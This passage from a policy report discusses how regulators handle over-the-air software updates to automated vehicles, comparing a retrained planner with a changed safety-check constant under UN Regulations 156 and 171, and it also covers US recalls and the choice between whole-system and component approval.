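5. The manufacturer delivers the update securely and makes sure that a failed installation leaves the vehicle safe.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) describes non-mandatory guidance on these duties, including how to assess an update's effect on compliance and protect over-the-air updates.

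The identification number is called an RxSWIN, where x is the number of a regulation. Automated lane keeping falls under Regulation 157, so its number is the R157SWIN. One number covers all the software relevant to that approval, even if it runs on several computers. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with the approval records, but it has to change only when the approval does. Two cars with the same number may therefore run different software if the manufacturer concluded that the difference did not affect compliance.

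The second step is therefore decisive, and the manufacturer takes it alone, though the authority can examine the reasoning in a later audit. In European aviation, by contrast, almost any change to the code of a level A or B program counts as major and goes to the authority first.

Some of the rules are still changing. In September 2026 the UN's working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, discussed adding software identification and update provisions to its regulations on braking, steering, emergency braking, lane keeping and driver assistance. It put a revised text on the agenda for its next session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*. Industry groups opposed a plan for a single authority to issue both a manufacturer's management system certificates and its vehicle approvals. They warned that manufacturers would then need two or three approvals of the same management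 system.

Nobody has settled how large a change to an automated driving system must be before it needs the authority's attention. The working group on automated driving lists "system updates and thresholds" among the items for its second phase, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

### A retrained planner and a changed check

Suppose an automated car has a learned planner and a rule-based check on its following distance. The check uses the RSS formula and assumes that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². At 30 m/s it enforces a gap of 83 metres. The manufacturer wants to release two updates.

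The first update retrains the planner and leaves the check unchanged. The evidence about the check's code remains valid. But the authority approved the whole car's driving, most of which has nothing to do with following distance, so the manufacturer has to find out whether the new planner still merges properly, gives way to ambulances and obeys temporary signs. It would probably repeat most of its simulations and some of its track and road tests.

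The manufacturer should also count how often the check intervenes. Suppose the old planner has a long record of one intervention per 1,000 km. In 100,000 km of simulation, the manufacturer would expect about 100 interventions, typically give or take about 10 by chance. If the new planner causes 130, the check may have handled all of them, but the new planner almost certainly depends on it more than the old one did.

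The European Commission calls a count like this a leading indicator because it can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. In research presented in October 2026, the Commission tested two simpler indicators on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first score means that the indicator ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. That is good enough to compare two versions of a planner over a large fleet, but it cannot show that a particular version is safe. Most individual warnings would also be false, because normal driving is so much more common than crashes.

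It is unclear whether the retrained planner needs an extension of the approval. If it adds city streets to a motorway feature, the approval documents no longer describe the system, and the manufacturer has to go to the authority. If every claim in the safety case still holds, Regulation 156 seems to let the manufacturer release the planner under its own certified process. Many updates fall between these two cases, such as a planner that changes lanes more assertively on the same roads. The amount of changed software doesn't indicate whether an extension is needed, since retraining can alter nearly every number in the network.

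In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit an "AI management system" covering a manufacturer's data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. Model updates made under it would not need renewed approval. This would suit how quickly machine-learning models change, but the authority might never examine the particular model on the road. An authority that audited only processes could end up like the FAA on the 737 MAX, which had delegated so much that it knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans.

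The second update changes one constant in the check and leaves the planner unchanged. The manufacturer now assumes that the car ahead will brake at no more than 6 m/s², which cuts the enforced gap from 83 metres to 64 and makes the ride smoother. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the automated car can hit it at about 44 km/h in the worst case that RSS allows for. Every claim in the safety case that relied on the longer gap needs a new argument.

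The case for an extension looks stronger here, because the check is part of the safety concept that the authority reviewed. But the outcome may depend on how the manufacturer wrote its documents. The update makes them wrong if they give the constant or the 83-metre gap, but if the manufacturer promised only a safe following distance, it can argue that nothing in them has changed. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to describe their safety layers vaguely, and authorities have a reason to insist on the numbers.

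In aviation, changing the check would cost more than retraining. The UN rules do not rank the two updates, and changing the check may even cost less under them, since engineers can calculate the effect of changing one constant but have to search for the effects of retraining.

The distinction may not exist in some cars. Japan has asked the working group to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Its October 2026 paper lists three concerns: it is hard to see how the model decides, to reproduce its behaviour, and to find the cause of a crash. An independent check with its own records would help with the third, since the records would at least show which commands it had blocked. Japan proposes identifying the issues and discussing whether such systems need their own requirements before amending the rules.

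### Regulation 171: the driver as safety layer

Driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under supervision fall under a different rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024. The driver remains responsible throughout, and approval does not allow the driver to stop watching the road, however well the system drives. In this report's terms, the driver is both monitor and fallback, as the operator was in Uber's test car. Tesla's supervised driving system, which the company brought to the Dutch vehicle authority, is one example.

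Regulation 171 has its own sections on software identification, modifications and monitoring in service, so an update goes through much the same steps as under Regulation 156. The safety argument is different because the driver is formally the safety layer. Better steering software leaves that layer unchanged on paper, but drivers pay less attention to a system that rarely makes mistakes. An update that halves the number of errors could leave the car no safer if drivers became half as likely to catch the rest. The manufacturer therefore needs evidence about how drivers behave with the new version, as well as about the software.

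An update that alters how the car checks the driver's attention changes the safety layer directly. A manufacturer that wanted to remove the need for supervision through an update would need approval under Regulation 185, with a safety case for a car that no human monitors.

### The United States: recalls instead of approvals

The American delegation voted for the GTR, but Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. Federal vehicle standards must be objective enough for a manufacturer to determine whether it complies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported ratifying the GTR but argued that its requirements for safety cases and management systems regulate a company's internal processes, which federal standards have not traditionally covered. It also found the draft unclear on what happens when a manufacturer changes the operational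 design domain after certification.

Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, had the opposite worry, that without independent assessment a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It also asked for reports of miles driven in automated mode, because crash counts mean little without them.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead. In July 2026 it invited comments on possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, management systems and improvements after deployment. The comment period runs until July 2027.

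Until Congress or NHTSA changes the rules, federal oversight mostly begins once the vehicles are on the road. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its software must recall the vehicles, even if the remedy is an over-the-air update. Waymo's driving system had no federal approval that a recall could reopen. The company has issued several recalls since 2024, and in November 2026 the car news site Carscoops reported two more, issued on the same day, one of which still had no fix.

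California did have a permission it could withdraw, and on 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, Fortune reported. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The cars kept running on city streets. The state had narrowed their operational design domain and left the software to Waymo.

A check on following distances would not have prevented these incidents, since a car can enter a closed road without coming too close to anything. Under whole-system rules, the subject at least comes up before approval. Under a British proposal for the UN guidance, for example, a system should have strategies for detecting and following the instructions of road safety agents, including an instruction to avoid a particular road. The strategy might not work, but an authority could have tested it.

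### Whole-system or component approval

The strongest reason to approve the whole system is that parts that are sound on their own can interact dangerously, as Volvo's brake did with Uber's radars and MCAS did with the 737's old sensors. An authority that examines the complete vehicle may notice such problems, which separate approvals of the parts could miss even if each approval was correct.

If the authority approved the driving as a whole, every update may require it to review the whole safety argument again, because no part of the software is clearly outside the approval. Similarly, if a supplier sells the same driving system to ten carmakers, ten sets of assessors may examine it.

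In an October 2026 paper, Britain's transport officials and its approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, begin to explore the alternative of approving an automated driving system as a "separate technical unit", a part with its own approval that a carmaker can then install. UN rules already allow separate approvals for parts such as tyres, lights and glazing. The officials expect independent audits of the supplier and fewer repeated assessments. The difficulties they list include splitting the requirements between supplier and carmaker, suppliers that withhold information, and unclear legal responsibility.

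Tyres are easy to approve separately because a few figures, such as size, load and speed rating, cover most of what matters for fitting them to a vehicle. A driving system depends on many more of the vehicle's properties. Suppose a supplier validates its system on a car that can always brake at 4 m/s², and a carmaker installs it in a heavy van that can guarantee only 3 m/s². The van needs a much longer following distance, so even flawless evidence from the supplier may not apply to it. A separate approval would have to list its assumptions about brakes, sensor positions and vehicle weight, and someone would have to check them in each vehicle. The British paper suggests something similar, with shared requirements for safety management and validation in the vehicle itself.

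Even this would give separate status to a complete driving system, not to the safety layer inside it. To approve the safety layer alone, an authority would have to say which requirements the layer fulfils. A following-distance check could be responsible for preventing one kind of collision, but the system as a whole would still have to avoid causing any collision and obey traffic rules. The working group's second phase opens in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its list of topics includes separate technical units, update thresholds and end-to-end systems.
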